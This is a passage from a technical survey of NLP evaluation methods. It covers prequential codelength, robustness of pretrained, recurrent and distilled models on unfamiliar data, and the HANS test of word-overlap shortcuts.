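|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.45 | 90 | 0.70 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.40 | 160 | 0.40 | 160 |
| Total | | | 400 | | 490 |

On a plot of loss against the number of labels, each block of labels forms a rectangle whose width is the number of labels in the block and whose height is the loss. The codelength is the total area of these rectangles, which is the area under a stepped version of the loss curve. Both models have the same loss after 400 labels, so a test at that point would show no difference between them. The small model's codelength is still 90 bits longer because it learned more slowly.

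Memorising the labels doesn't shorten the code, because memorised labels don't help the model predict the next block. Blier and Ollivier prove that hardly any set of random labels can be compressed by any method, even though a large network can fit such labels perfectly. Real labels compress well. Blier and Ollivier's best network compressed the 60,000 labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 199 kilobits (kbits) to 4.1, and the CIFAR-10 labels from 166 to 45.3.

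### BERT and ELMo in kilobits

Yogatama and colleagues, whose learning curves for MNLI and SQuAD flatten at around 40,000 examples, also computed codelengths for both tasks. They split SQuAD into eight blocks of 10,000 examples and MNLI into ten blocks of 40,000. On MNLI, they report 89.25 kbits for BERT and 132.17 kbits for the recurrent model built on ELMo. These codelengths rank the two models in the same order as their accuracies do.

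On SQuAD they also tested versions of both models that had trained on other labelled tasks first, including two other question-answering datasets.

| Model | Final F1 on SQuAD | Codelength (kbits) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.5 | 102.4 |
| BERT, after other labelled tasks | 87.1 | 31.7 |
| ELMo model | 81.8 | 113.0 |
| ELMo model, after other labelled tasks | 82.3 | 54.5 |

The extra training barely changes the final F1 but cuts BERT's codelength by more than two thirds. Before seeing any SQuAD examples, BERT already scored an F1 of 62.9 and the ELMo model 43.3. Yogatama and colleagues therefore used these models to encode the first block, whereas the other two started from a uniform code. They give this as a major reason for the difference. The codelength counts only SQuAD labels, not those of the other tasks.

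### The published totals are too small

The MNLI totals can't be the sums that the formula defines. The first block contains 40,000 labels with three possible values, so a uniform code needs 40,000 × log₂ 3 bits, or 63.4 kbits. For BERT, that leaves about 26 kbits for the other 360,000 labels. Whenever the network's top prediction is wrong, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so encoding it takes at least one bit. BERT could therefore have made at most 26,000 mistakes, an error rate of about 7%, but BERT-Base gets about 16% of MNLI wrong even after training on the full set.

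The SQuAD totals fail a similar test. If the first 10,000 answers had used up all of BERT's 102.4 kbits, each would have taken about 10 bits, enough to pick one of roughly 1,200 possible answers. But a passage of only 50 words contains 1,275 stretches of text that could be the answer, and most SQuAD passages are longer than that.

Yogatama and colleagues give no explanation, but a likely one is that they used logarithms to base 10 instead of base 2. The first MNLI block would then take 19.1 thousand units, and each later label an average of 0.19 units, or 0.65 bits, which is a believable loss for a model with BERT's error rate. The ELMo model's average would be 1.04 bits. Natural logarithms fit badly. They would leave so short a codelength for BERT's later labels that it could reach a 16% error rate only by giving its answer a probability near 1 whenever it was right and no more than about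 one half whenever it was wrong.

Another experiment supports the base-10 explanation. In *Rissanen Data Analysis*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) compressed up to 10,000 MNLI labels to about half the codelength needed without reading the sentences. The published BERT total is 14% of the uniform codelength, or 47% after conversion from base 10.

This remains a guess. If it is right, every total is too small by a factor of 3.3, so the rankings and ratios still hold. Otherwise the ratios may be wrong too, so these figures are safest to use for ranking the models.

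### Block size and data order

The choice of blocks affects the result. If the sender in the invented example transmitted the first 400 labels without a model, both models would need 400 + 160 = 560 bits, and the pretrained model's advantage would disappear. Yogatama and colleagues' MNLI codelengths have this problem because their first block covers the first 40,000 examples, so the totals leave out the part of the curve where pretraining should matter most.

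Smaller early blocks solve this. Blier and Ollivier began with 8 labels on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10 and doubled the number at each step. Perez and colleagues began with 64 and used nine blocks, each training set larger than the last by the same factor. Retraining after every label would give the most exact curve, but the amount of computation would grow with the square of the dataset's size.

The order of the examples also matters, because a lucky first block shortens the code for later blocks. This effect can be large on small datasets. Perez and colleagues average over five random seeds, each with its own order and starting weights. The problem seems minor on larger datasets. *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023), which uses codelength to compare vision networks, found that reordering the data caused little trouble in practice.

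### The cost of a slow start

A large network can do worse than guessing when its training set is very small, and these early losses keep its total codelength high long after its predictions improve. Blier and Ollivier found this with a large image network on CIFAR-10. After 1,000 labels, the network encoded new labels in fewer bits than a uniform code, but its total codelength fell below the uniform code's only after about 5,000 labels.

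The usual remedy is to let the sender switch models between blocks and tell the receiver which one to use. Blier and Ollivier cut the CIFAR-10 codelength from 45.3 to 34.6 kbits by switching between four options, and to 34.9 kbits by switching only between versions of one network trained for different lengths of time. Perez and colleagues chose among ten models, from a simple word-counting classifier to RoBERTa-Large, and naming one of the ten takes only 3.3 bits per block.

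Whether a slow start should count against a model depends on what caused it. It should count if the goal is to find which model needs fewer labels. But when BERT-Large fails on a small dataset because of a poor training recipe, its codelength partly measures the recipe.

Overconfidence also raises codelength without affecting accuracy. Fine-tuned BERT models are almost always certain of their answers, and on a two-label task a wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds 6.6 bits, compared with 1.3 bits at 60% confidence. Perez and colleagues reduced this problem by rescaling each model's confidence using held-out examples. Without this step, a BiLSTM with lower accuracy but more cautious probabilities could have a shorter code than BERT.

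### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. If two models' loss curves cross, the codelength can favour one model on a small dataset and the other on a large one. In their constructed example, one model's input is the correct label with occasional errors, so it does well immediately but never improves. The other model's input is raw data from which the exact rule can be worked out, so it needs many examples but then makes no mistakes.

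The same thing happened with real data. Whitney and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify parts of speech from the output of ELMo's three layers. Layer 0 represents each word on its own, and the other two also use the context. The codelengths are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codelength, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
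| Codelength, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples layer 0 has the shortest code, and with 474,838 it has by far the longest.

The power law used for learning curves shows why. If the loss after i examples is c + a·i^(−b), with b below 1, the codelength for n examples is approximately

$$c\,n + \frac{a}{1-b}\,n^{1-b}$$

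The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with the best model the network could become, and the second is the extra bits needed while the network is still learning. With c = 0.3, a = 1 and b = 0.5, the second term accounts for 20 of the 50 bits at 100 examples, but only 200 of the 3,200 bits at 10,000. On a dataset as large as MNLI, codelength therefore depends mostly on the loss after the curve flattens.

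Whitney and colleagues propose two measures that start from a target loss, ε, instead of a dataset. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples at which the expected loss reaches ε, as in the last row of the table. Dividing one model's figure by another's gives the data ratio at that loss. The other measure, surplus description length, adds up only the loss above the target:

$$\text{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\; L(i)-\varepsilon\big)$$

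Here L(i) is the expected loss after i examples. In the invented example with 800 labels, a target of 0.4 bits gives a surplus of 80 bits for the pretrained model and 170 bits for the small one. More labels would not change either figure as long as the losses stay at or below 0.4 bits. If the data run out before a model reaches the target, both measures give only a lower bound, which is more useful than ranking the models too early.

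The choice of target can still change the ranking, just as the dataset size can. When two curves cross, a loose target favours the model that does better on small datasets, while a strict one favours the other. The target must also lie above the asymptotic loss. If it is set exactly there, the surplus for a power-law curve grows without limit whenever b is 1 or less, which covers the exponents that Hestness and colleagues measured. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on all the raw data and using its loss as the target. They accept that ordinary validation performance may be enough for someone who will only ever have one fixed dataset.

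Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020), in *Small Data, Big Decisions*, varied the training-set size over several orders of magnitude and found that training on smaller subsets can make the choice between models more reliable while using less compute. It is safest to publish the loss for each block along with the total, so that readers can see whether the curves cross.

### Codelength as a test of what a network represents

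A probe is a small classifier that predicts parts of speech or similar features from a frozen network's representations, as in the MiniBERTa experiments. High accuracy suggests that the network represents the feature, but the probe may have learned it on its own. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, tested for this with a control task, which gives each word a random tag that stays the same in every context. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising the tag for each word.

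On ELMo's layer 0, the probe was 93.7% accurate on the real parts of speech and 96.3% on the random tags, which would suggest that the network represents the random tags better. But the codelength was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kbits compared with 302 for the random ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the codelength was never shorter for the random tags. Ranking the layers by codelength also gave the same order for all five random seeds, while the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy depended on the seed.

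Perez and colleagues used codelength to study datasets. Shuffling the words of each MNLI example raised the codelength from about 50% to 75% of the baseline. On CoLA, shuffled sentences gave no compression, as one would expect of a test of grammar. On a multi-step question-answering task, answers to intermediate questions helped mostly when the model had seen little data. This partly explains why earlier studies, which tested only fully trained models, found little benefit.

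### Uses with large language models

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, ask whether fine-tuning teaches a language model something new or only brings out an ability it already had. Final accuracy can be the same in both cases. They subtract n times the final model's test loss from the codelength, which leaves the bits due to learning. If both models in the invented example finished with a test loss of 0.35 bits, this excess would be 400 − 280 = 120 bits for the pretrained model and 210 for the small one, so the small one had to learn more from the labels. Unlike the surplus description length, the excess needs neither a target nor unlimited data. It depends on the training procedure, and overtraining can make it negative.

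Codelength is also useful for choosing settings when labels are scarce. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tests the model on each example before training on it, so it doesn't have to set aside labels for validation. The score includes mistakes the model makes early in training, so it can't be compared with accuracy on a separate test set.

A prompted model can produce such a curve without retraining, because it predicts each example in its prompt from those before it. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, show that the losses on these examples match, on average, the loss on held-out examples after a prompt of the same length. Their measurements on GPT-2 agree within about two standard errors.

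Codelength doesn't distinguish a shortcut from real understanding, since both make the labels in the training source easier to predict, but it does suggest when a network might learn one rather than the other. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a network as choosing the rule with the lowest total of the bits needed to describe the rule and the extra bits needed to encode each of the n labels with it. Suppose a shortcut takes 50 bits to describe and 0.3 extra bits per label, while the intended rule takes 500 bits and 0.05 extra bits per label. The shortcut has the lower total up to 1,800 examples, and the intended rule does after that. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on altered images of digits, with colour as the shortcut, changed rules in the order this calculation predicts. At still larger n, a more complicated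 cue that works only in the training source can have the lowest total.

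## Accuracy on unfamiliar data: pretrained, recurrent and distilled models compared

Accuracy gaps, data ratios and codelengths all describe how well a model performs on new examples from its training source. To measure how well it performs on other data, researchers usually train it on all their labelled examples and then test it on examples from another source.

Researchers can compare models by their accuracy on unfamiliar data, or by the drop, which is accuracy on familiar data minus accuracy on unfamiliar data. The model with the highest accuracy on unfamiliar data may not have the smallest drop.

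### A change of genre

MNLI offers the mildest test, because its mismatched test set differs from the training data only in genre. Tang and colleagues list scores on both test sets for BERT, for a BiLSTM on top of ELMo, and for their own BiLSTM with and without distillation:

| Model | Matched genres | Mismatched genres | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 86.7 | 85.9 | 0.8 |
| BERT-Base | 84.6 | 83.4 | 1.2 |
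| BiLSTM on ELMo | 74.1 | 74.5 | −0.4 |
| BiLSTM, distilled | 73.0 | 72.6 | 0.4 |
| BiLSTM, labels only | 68.7 | 68.3 | 0.4 |

On the new genres, BERT-Large is 17.6 points more accurate than the plain BiLSTM, but its drop in accuracy from the familiar genres is twice as large. The drops are too small to rank the models, because with nearly 10,000 pairs in each test set, the standard error of the drop is about half a point for BERT-Large and two thirds of a point for the BiLSTM. BERT-Large's lead on the new genres is far larger than these errors.

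The small drops show that a classifier trained partly on telephone conversations can handle letters and face-to-face conversations about as well as the genres it was trained on, but not that it would handle every kind of inference problem. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair, following the same instructions in every genre. If their writing habits give away the answer, they do so in both test sets, and a model that relies on those habits would lose no accuracy on the unfamiliar genres.

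### SQuAD models on other questions

Yogatama and colleagues tried a larger change by running their best SQuAD models, BERT-Base and the recurrent model built on ELMo, on four other question sets without further training. TriviaQA has questions by trivia enthusiasts and passages from the web. In QuAC, a student questions a teacher about a Wikipedia article. QA-SRL has questions about who did what in a sentence, and in QA-ZRE the task of finding a particular fact, such as a person's birthplace, is written as a question.

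In a separate experiment, they trained both models on all of these datasets together, along with SQuAD and two inference datasets. The scores are F1:

| Test set | BERT, trained on SQuAD | ELMo model, trained on SQuAD | BERT, trained on everything | ELMo model, trained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 86.5 | 81.8 | 85.4 | 78.3 |
| TriviaQA | 35.6 | 32.9 | 72.5 | 57.1 |
| QuAC | 56.2 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 54.3 |
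| QA-SRL | 77.5 | 68.7 | 85.0 | 67.3 |
| QA-ZRE | 55.3 | 60.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |

BERT's 4.7-point lead over ELMo on SQuAD does not predict how the two compare on other datasets. The lead grows to 11.2 points on QuAC, but BERT trails by 4.9 on QA-ZRE. QA-ZRE has almost 5,000 test questions, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance. ELMo builds its word vectors from letters, which might help with unusual names, but Yogatama and colleagues did not test this. On TriviaQA, BERT is more accurate but drops further from its SQuAD score, by 50.9 points against 48.9. That test set has only 300 questions, so neither difference means much.

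A drop in score on unfamiliar data combines the effects of unfamiliarity and question difficulty. BERT's score falls about 30 points from SQuAD to QuAC and about 31 from SQuAD to QA-ZRE (the two right-hand columns). When trained on all the datasets, it reaches 88.2 on QA-ZRE but only 60.0 on QuAC. So most of the loss on QA-ZRE came from unfamiliarity, whereas QuAC's questions are hard even for a model trained on them.

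### LSTMs and transformers on seven datasets

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, made the broadest comparison between recurrent networks and transformers. They used seven datasets, covering sentiment, inference, reading comprehension and sentence similarity. They split some by source, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, and paired others, such as SST-2 (short expert film reviews) with IMDb (full-length amateur ones). The older models used word counts, averaged word vectors, LSTMs or convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short runs of words. The newer ones were BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. They tuned the older models on familiar data only.

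The largest drops were on sentence similarity, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100. An LSTM with word2vec vectors, trained on image captions, scored 75.7 on other image captions and 38.3 on video captions. RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3 on the same two tests. When the models were trained on news headlines and tested on pairs of news sentences, the LSTM fell from 66.2 to −1.9, which is no better than guessing, and BERT-Large fell from 88.3 to 63.6.

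On film reviews the two measures disagree:

| Model | Trained on SST-2, tested on SST-2 | Trained on SST-2, tested on IMDb | Drop | Trained on IMDb, tested on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, word2vec | 87.5 | 78.0 | 9.5 | 89.9 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 87.4 | 82.1 | 5.3 | 91.3 |
| Convolutional network, GloVe | 84.8 | 81.0 | 3.8 | 91.0 |
| BERT-Base | 91.9 | 87.5 | 4.4 | 91.8 |
| BERT-Large | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 92.9 |
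| RoBERTa-Large | 95.6 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 94.3 |

The convolutional network's accuracy drops less than that of either BERT model, and the accuracy of the LSTM with GloVe vectors drops as much as BERT-Large's. But on IMDb, BERT-Large is 7.3 points more accurate than the convolutional network and 6.2 points more accurate than that LSTM.

The last column gives a fairer comparison because it keeps the test reviews the same and changes only the training data. Training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowers accuracy by 10.0 points for the convolutional network and 9.2 for the GloVe LSTM, but by only 4.6 for BERT-Large and 1.5 for RoBERTa. The older models' drops are small in the earlier comparison partly because they find IMDb's long reviews easier than SST-2's single sentences, which offsets much of the harm from unfamiliar data. The two training sets also differ in size, so the figures in the last column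 are approximate, but the transformers' advantage is large.

When restaurant reviews differ from the training data only in cuisine, the shift is small, and the models lose similar amounts of accuracy and rank in much the same order as on familiar data. Across the twelve pairs of cuisines, the LSTM with word2vec vectors and BERT-Base both lose an average of 0.8 points. BERT-Base still averages 90.5% on the unfamiliar cuisines, compared with 87.8% for the LSTM.

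Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller drops. BERT-Large loses more than BERT-Base in the table above, although it is still slightly more accurate on IMDb. RoBERTa-Large is similar in size and design to BERT-Large but has a much smaller drop, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more varied pretraining text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because the models built on GloVe were more fragile than BERT even though GloVe's vectors come from about 840 billion tokens and BERT's pretraining used roughly 3 billion.

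Their evidence that distillation is harmful is weaker. On reading comprehension, DistilBERT trained on CNN articles fell 10.2 points, from 45.0 to 34.8, when tested on Daily Mail articles, while BERT-Base fell 6.6. But the Daily Mail questions are harder. A DistilBERT trained on them scores only 36.7, so training on CNN articles instead lowers its score by 1.9 points, compared with 1.5 for BERT-Base. Every model trained on Daily Mail articles except RoBERTa scored higher on CNN articles than on Daily Mail articles. On the restaurant reviews, DistilBERT did better than BERT-Base, averaging 91.6% on unfamiliar cuisines.

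A model can also be useful on unfamiliar text if it is less confident there, so that a person can check its answer. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the confidence of SST-2 classifiers on film reviews and on unrelated text, such as newsgroup posts. BERT-Base was less confident about the unrelated text than about a film review in 88% of comparisons, and DistilBERT in 83%. The figures for the two LSTMs were 49% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

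### GLUE-X

In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended this kind of test to eight of the nine GLUE tasks. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained transformers on the usual training sets and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. For sentiment, these were customer reviews from Amazon, Yelp and other sites. The study included no recurrent networks, so it compares only pretrained models.

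| Model | Parameters (millions) | Average on GLUE | Average on GLUE-X | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-Large | 334 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% |
| ELECTRA-Base | 109 | 85.9 | 67.8 | 21.1% |
| BERT-Large | 335 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0% |
| T5-Small | 61 | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6% |
| ALBERT-Base | 12 | 82.6 | 65.3 | 20.9% |
| BERT-Base | 109 | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9% |
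| DistilBERT | 66 | 80.2 | 61.9 | 22.8% |

The relative drop is the drop divided by the score on familiar data. T5-Small, a transformer pretrained to generate text, has the fifth-smallest relative drop of the 19 models, and ELECTRA-Base has the fifteenth. But ELECTRA-Base is the better choice for classifying unfamiliar text, because it ranks eighth in accuracy there and T5-Small ranks twelfth. T5-Small's drop is smaller mostly because it scored lower on GLUE, the familiar data.

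Model size is also a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. ALBERT-Base, with only 12 million parameters, beats BERT-Base and DistilBERT on the unfamiliar sets. DistilBERT trails BERT-Base by 1.9 points on GLUE and 2.2 on GLUE-X, so in this benchmark the gap is only slightly wider on unfamiliar data.

The averages combine very different tasks. BERT-Base loses 3.5 points on sentiment, while its correlation score on CoLA falls from 59.8 to 17.7. The unfamiliar test set that replaces CoLA comes from high-school English exams. One of its unacceptable answers is "Yes, there isn't", a mistake quite unlike those in linguistics books, and people scored only 59.0 on the set. On MNLI, BERT-Base averages 70.9 over three unfamiliar sets. It usually scores about 83 on one of these, the mismatched set, so if the three count equally, the other two average about 65. The mismatched set is the mild test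 included in GLUE, and it therefore greatly overstates how well BERT-Base handles unfamiliar data.

Yang and colleagues also report that people's accuracy falls by only about 8%, from 87.1 to 80.1, which is less than any model's. The 87.1 matches Nangia and Bowman's estimate, which came from crowd workers, whereas the GLUE-X annotators had degrees, so the human drop may compare two different groups of people. This problem doesn't affect the human accuracy of 80.1, which is 5.5 points above the best model's.

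GPT-3.5, prompted with one worked example per label, averaged 78.4 on the GLUE tasks and 66.9 on the unfamiliar sets. Its drop of 11.5 points was smaller than ELECTRA-Large's 14.6, but ELECTRA-Large was more accurate on both. GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on GLUE's labelled examples, though its pretraining data may have included some, so neither group of datasets should be much more familiar to it than the other. Much of its drop probably comes from harder tests and different labelling conventions, which must also explain some of the fine-tuned models' drops. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its scores don't show what current models can do.

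### Different unfamiliar datasets, different winners

A benchmark average is useful only if success on one unfamiliar dataset helps predict success on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, 2025) tested this with openly available language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, ranging from 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, another inference dataset, and tested it on seven other sets of sentence pairs, with three runs per model. Every task had two labels, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

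| Trained on SNLI, tested on | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| PAWS (reworded sentences) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT leads by 16 points on SciTail, and OLMo2 leads by 20 on PAWS. A researcher who used only one of these test sets could have judged either model more robust, depending on which set they chose.

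Better models tend to do better everywhere, which could make results on different test sets look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues measured accuracy on every dataset at several points during fine-tuning. They predicted accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset from accuracy on the familiar data at the same point, then checked whether the prediction errors for two datasets rose and fell together. The errors did so for some pairs and moved in opposite directions for others, and the same pair could behave differently in different models. These results describe fluctuations within a training run, and 128 examples is a very small training set, so models with full training sets might be more consistent. The results are still a good reason to use several unfamiliar test sets.

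### Why a student can differ from its teacher elsewhere

Distillation reduces disagreement between student and teacher on the transfer set, but even a perfect match there doesn't limit how often they disagree on text from another source. Suppose a teacher is fine-tuned to classify sentiment in film reviews, and a BiLSTM is trained to match its outputs on a million more film reviews. The teacher will probably classify "the bread was stale" as a complaint, because "stale" appeared many times in its pretraining data. If the word never occurs in the transfer set, the BiLSTM has only the word's vector to use. Tang and colleagues' method of altering sentences can't solve this, because it draws replacement words from the training data. The two models can also reach the same answers on the transfer set for different reasons, for example if the student uses a shortcut and the teacher doesn't.

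A distilled model and its teacher disagree surprisingly often, even on familiar data. *Beyond Preserved Accuracy* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured label loyalty, the share of examples on which a compressed model gives the same answer as the original. On MNLI, DistilBERT was 82.4% accurate and its teacher, BERT-Base, was 84.5% accurate, but they gave the same answer on only 88.9% of the examples. DistilBERT was therefore wrong where BERT was right on at least 2.1% of all examples, and right where BERT was wrong on at most 4.5%.

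Training a small model to match BERT's outputs made little difference in an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They took the bottom six layers of the fine-tuned BERT and trained them further, either on the labels or only on BERT's probabilities. Accuracy was 81.1% in both cases, and agreement with BERT was 87.7% with labels and 89.2% with probabilities. All three models were easy to fool when the researchers swapped words until the answer changed, but the small model trained on probabilities was slightly more robust than the one trained on labels, keeping 6.2% accuracy compared with 4.4%. BERT kept 8.1%.

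### Distilled models on harder tests

Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, compared BERT-Base with four six-layer networks, each with 66 million parameters. DistilBERT and MiniLM had learned to imitate BERT during pretraining. The other two, which had not, were BERT's bottom six layers and a small BERT pretrained in the ordinary way. The researchers fine-tuned all five on MNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and tested them on HANS and on a version of FEVER that removes cues in the wording of the claims.

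| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| BERT-Base's bottom six layers | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Small BERT, no distillation | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

DistilBERT is 1.9 points behind BERT-Base on MNLI and 8.6 behind on HANS. Du and colleagues divide each compressed model's relative drop by BERT-Base's, so a ratio above 1 means a larger drop than BERT-Base's. DistilBERT's ratio on MNLI is about 1.3. Averaged over MNLI, FEVER and QQP, the ratio is 1.16 for both distilled models and the bottom six layers, and 1.13 for the small BERT. They conclude that the compression process itself plays a significant role in these drops.

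The table is only weak evidence that distillation itself causes the poor results on HANS. The two networks without distillation did almost as badly as the distilled ones, which suggests that the main problem is having six layers instead of twelve. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, and all four small networks score close to that, so the differences between them mean little. A ratio based on the drop in accuracy also favours a model that does worse on familiar data, and BERT's bottom six layers had the lowest MNLI score of all.

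Removing weights from a network shows more clearly that a model can get worse on unfamiliar data without getting worse on familiar data. When Du and colleagues deleted the 20% of BERT-Base's weights closest to zero, accuracy rose slightly on MNLI, from 84.2% to 84.4%, but fell on HANS, from 59.8% to 55.5%.

### What the transfer set can fix

If the problem is that student and teacher disagree outside the transfer set, a transfer set with a wider range of texts should help. *How to Select One Among All?* (Li, Rashid and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of distilling RoBERTa-Large into a six-layer student. One method blanks out 30% of the words in each training example and has a second network fill the gaps so that teacher and student disagree as much as possible. The student then learns from those examples. The paper's own method combines this with softened teacher outputs early in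 training.

| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, the teacher | 90.2 | 78.2 | 91.5 | 43.3 |
| DistilRoBERTa, no task distillation | 83.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 | 34.8 |
| Softened outputs | 84.5 | 61.2 | 91.6 | 35.8 |
| Texts that provoke disagreement | 86.3 | 63.6 | 92.0 | 38.3 |
| Both | 87.2 | 68.6 | 91.6 | 35.2 |

Li and colleagues' combined method recovers 10 of the 19.6 points that separate DistilRoBERTa from its teacher on HANS, leaving the student 9.6 points behind. On MNLI the student remains 3.0 points behind. The method gains almost nothing on PAWS. Three of the four students match or beat the teacher on QQP but are at least 5 points less accurate on PAWS, a loss that is not visible in QQP scores alone.

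Changing the teacher's answers can also help. Du and colleagues trained MiniLM on BERT's probabilities for the MNLI training examples, which raised its HANS score from 51.4 to 53.7. They then made BERT's probabilities less certain on easy examples, which they identified by comparing the errors of five versions of BERT with different numbers of weights removed. This raised MiniLM's score to 57.8, 2 points below BERT's, without lowering its accuracy on MNLI.

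Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, found the same weakness in newer models. They trained two students, a DeBERTa encoder with 71 million parameters and a Qwen model with 494 million, each using a larger model of the same family as its teacher. After ordinary distillation on MNLI, the students scored 82.0 and 81.9 on MNLI but 52.3 and 51.7 on HANS. Kannangara and Dutta report that the gap between teacher and student is much larger on unfamiliar data than on familiar data.

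Here too, the best student changes with the test set. On SQuAD-v2, a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, the Qwen student scores 75.5 and the DeBERTa student 70.6. The Qwen student also scores higher on questions that people typed into a search engine (40.9 to 28.2), but lower on questions about news articles (16.4 to 39.5).

As a remedy, Kannangara and Dutta had a language model write five paraphrases of each training example, changing the style and sentence structure but not the meaning. They also gave more weight to examples on which the teacher's answer stayed the same across the paraphrases. For the DeBERTa student, the F1 scores were:

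| Distillation method | SQuAD-v2 (familiar) | News questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| With paraphrases | 51.5 | 54.4 | 51.9 |
| With paraphrases and weighting | 51.4 | 55.1 | 52.1 |

Nearly all the improvement comes from the paraphrases, with the weighting adding less than a point. The student also scores 19 points lower on the familiar data, SQuAD-v2. That loss accounts for more than half of the change in the drop on news questions, which goes from 31.2 points to −3.7. About half of SQuAD-v2's test questions have no answer in the passage, so a student that had stopped declining to answer would score around 50 there and do better wherever most questions have answers. That could explain part of the gain without any better understanding of the passages. On inference, the same method raised scores on both the familiar data (MNLI, from 82.0 to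 84.7) and the unfamiliar data (HANS, from 52.3 to 61.5).

Distillation can also help on unfamiliar text when it takes place during pretraining, with a broad collection of text as the transfer set. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) measures how well language models predict text from their training source and from other sources. Compared with pretraining without a teacher, distillation improved prediction by up to 4.3% on the training source and up to 8.9% on the others. One teacher with 700 million parameters made its student 0.3% worse on the training source but 1.6% better on the others. Most of the discouraging results instead compare a student with its much larger teacher.

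## How accuracy on unfamiliar data changes as the training set grows

The comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar data so far use a single training-set size, usually the largest available, so they can't show whether more labels from the same source would help. A larger training set teaches a model more about the task, but also more about the habits of the people who wrote the examples. On the best-studied test, accuracy on unfamiliar data seems to fall at first as the training set grows and to rise only much later.

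### The word-overlap shortcut

If every word of the second sentence in an MNLI pair also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A network that relied only on shared words would get this pair right, but it would also wrongly predict that "The actor was paid by the judge" implies "The actor paid the judge".

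To find out whether networks use this shortcut, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS test set. It covers three versions of the shortcut, which treat the second sentence as true in these cases:

- It uses only words from the first sentence. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- It is an unbroken run of words from the first sentence. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
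- It is a complete grammatical unit of the first sentence. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each version, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one, then filled in each template 1,000 times. A model that always answers "follows" therefore gets exactly half of the 30,000 pairs right. A model that scores near 50% overall has usually scored nearly 100% on one half and nearly 0% on the other.

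Four networks were trained on MNLI. One matches words between the two sentences and ignores word order. ESIM is a BiLSTM that also compares the sentences word by word, SPINN is a recurrent network that follows each sentence's grammatical structure, and the fourth is BERT-Base.

| Accuracy | MNLI | HANS, shortcut right | Shared words, shortcut wrong | Run of words, shortcut wrong | Grammatical unit, shortcut wrong |
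|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT-Base | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

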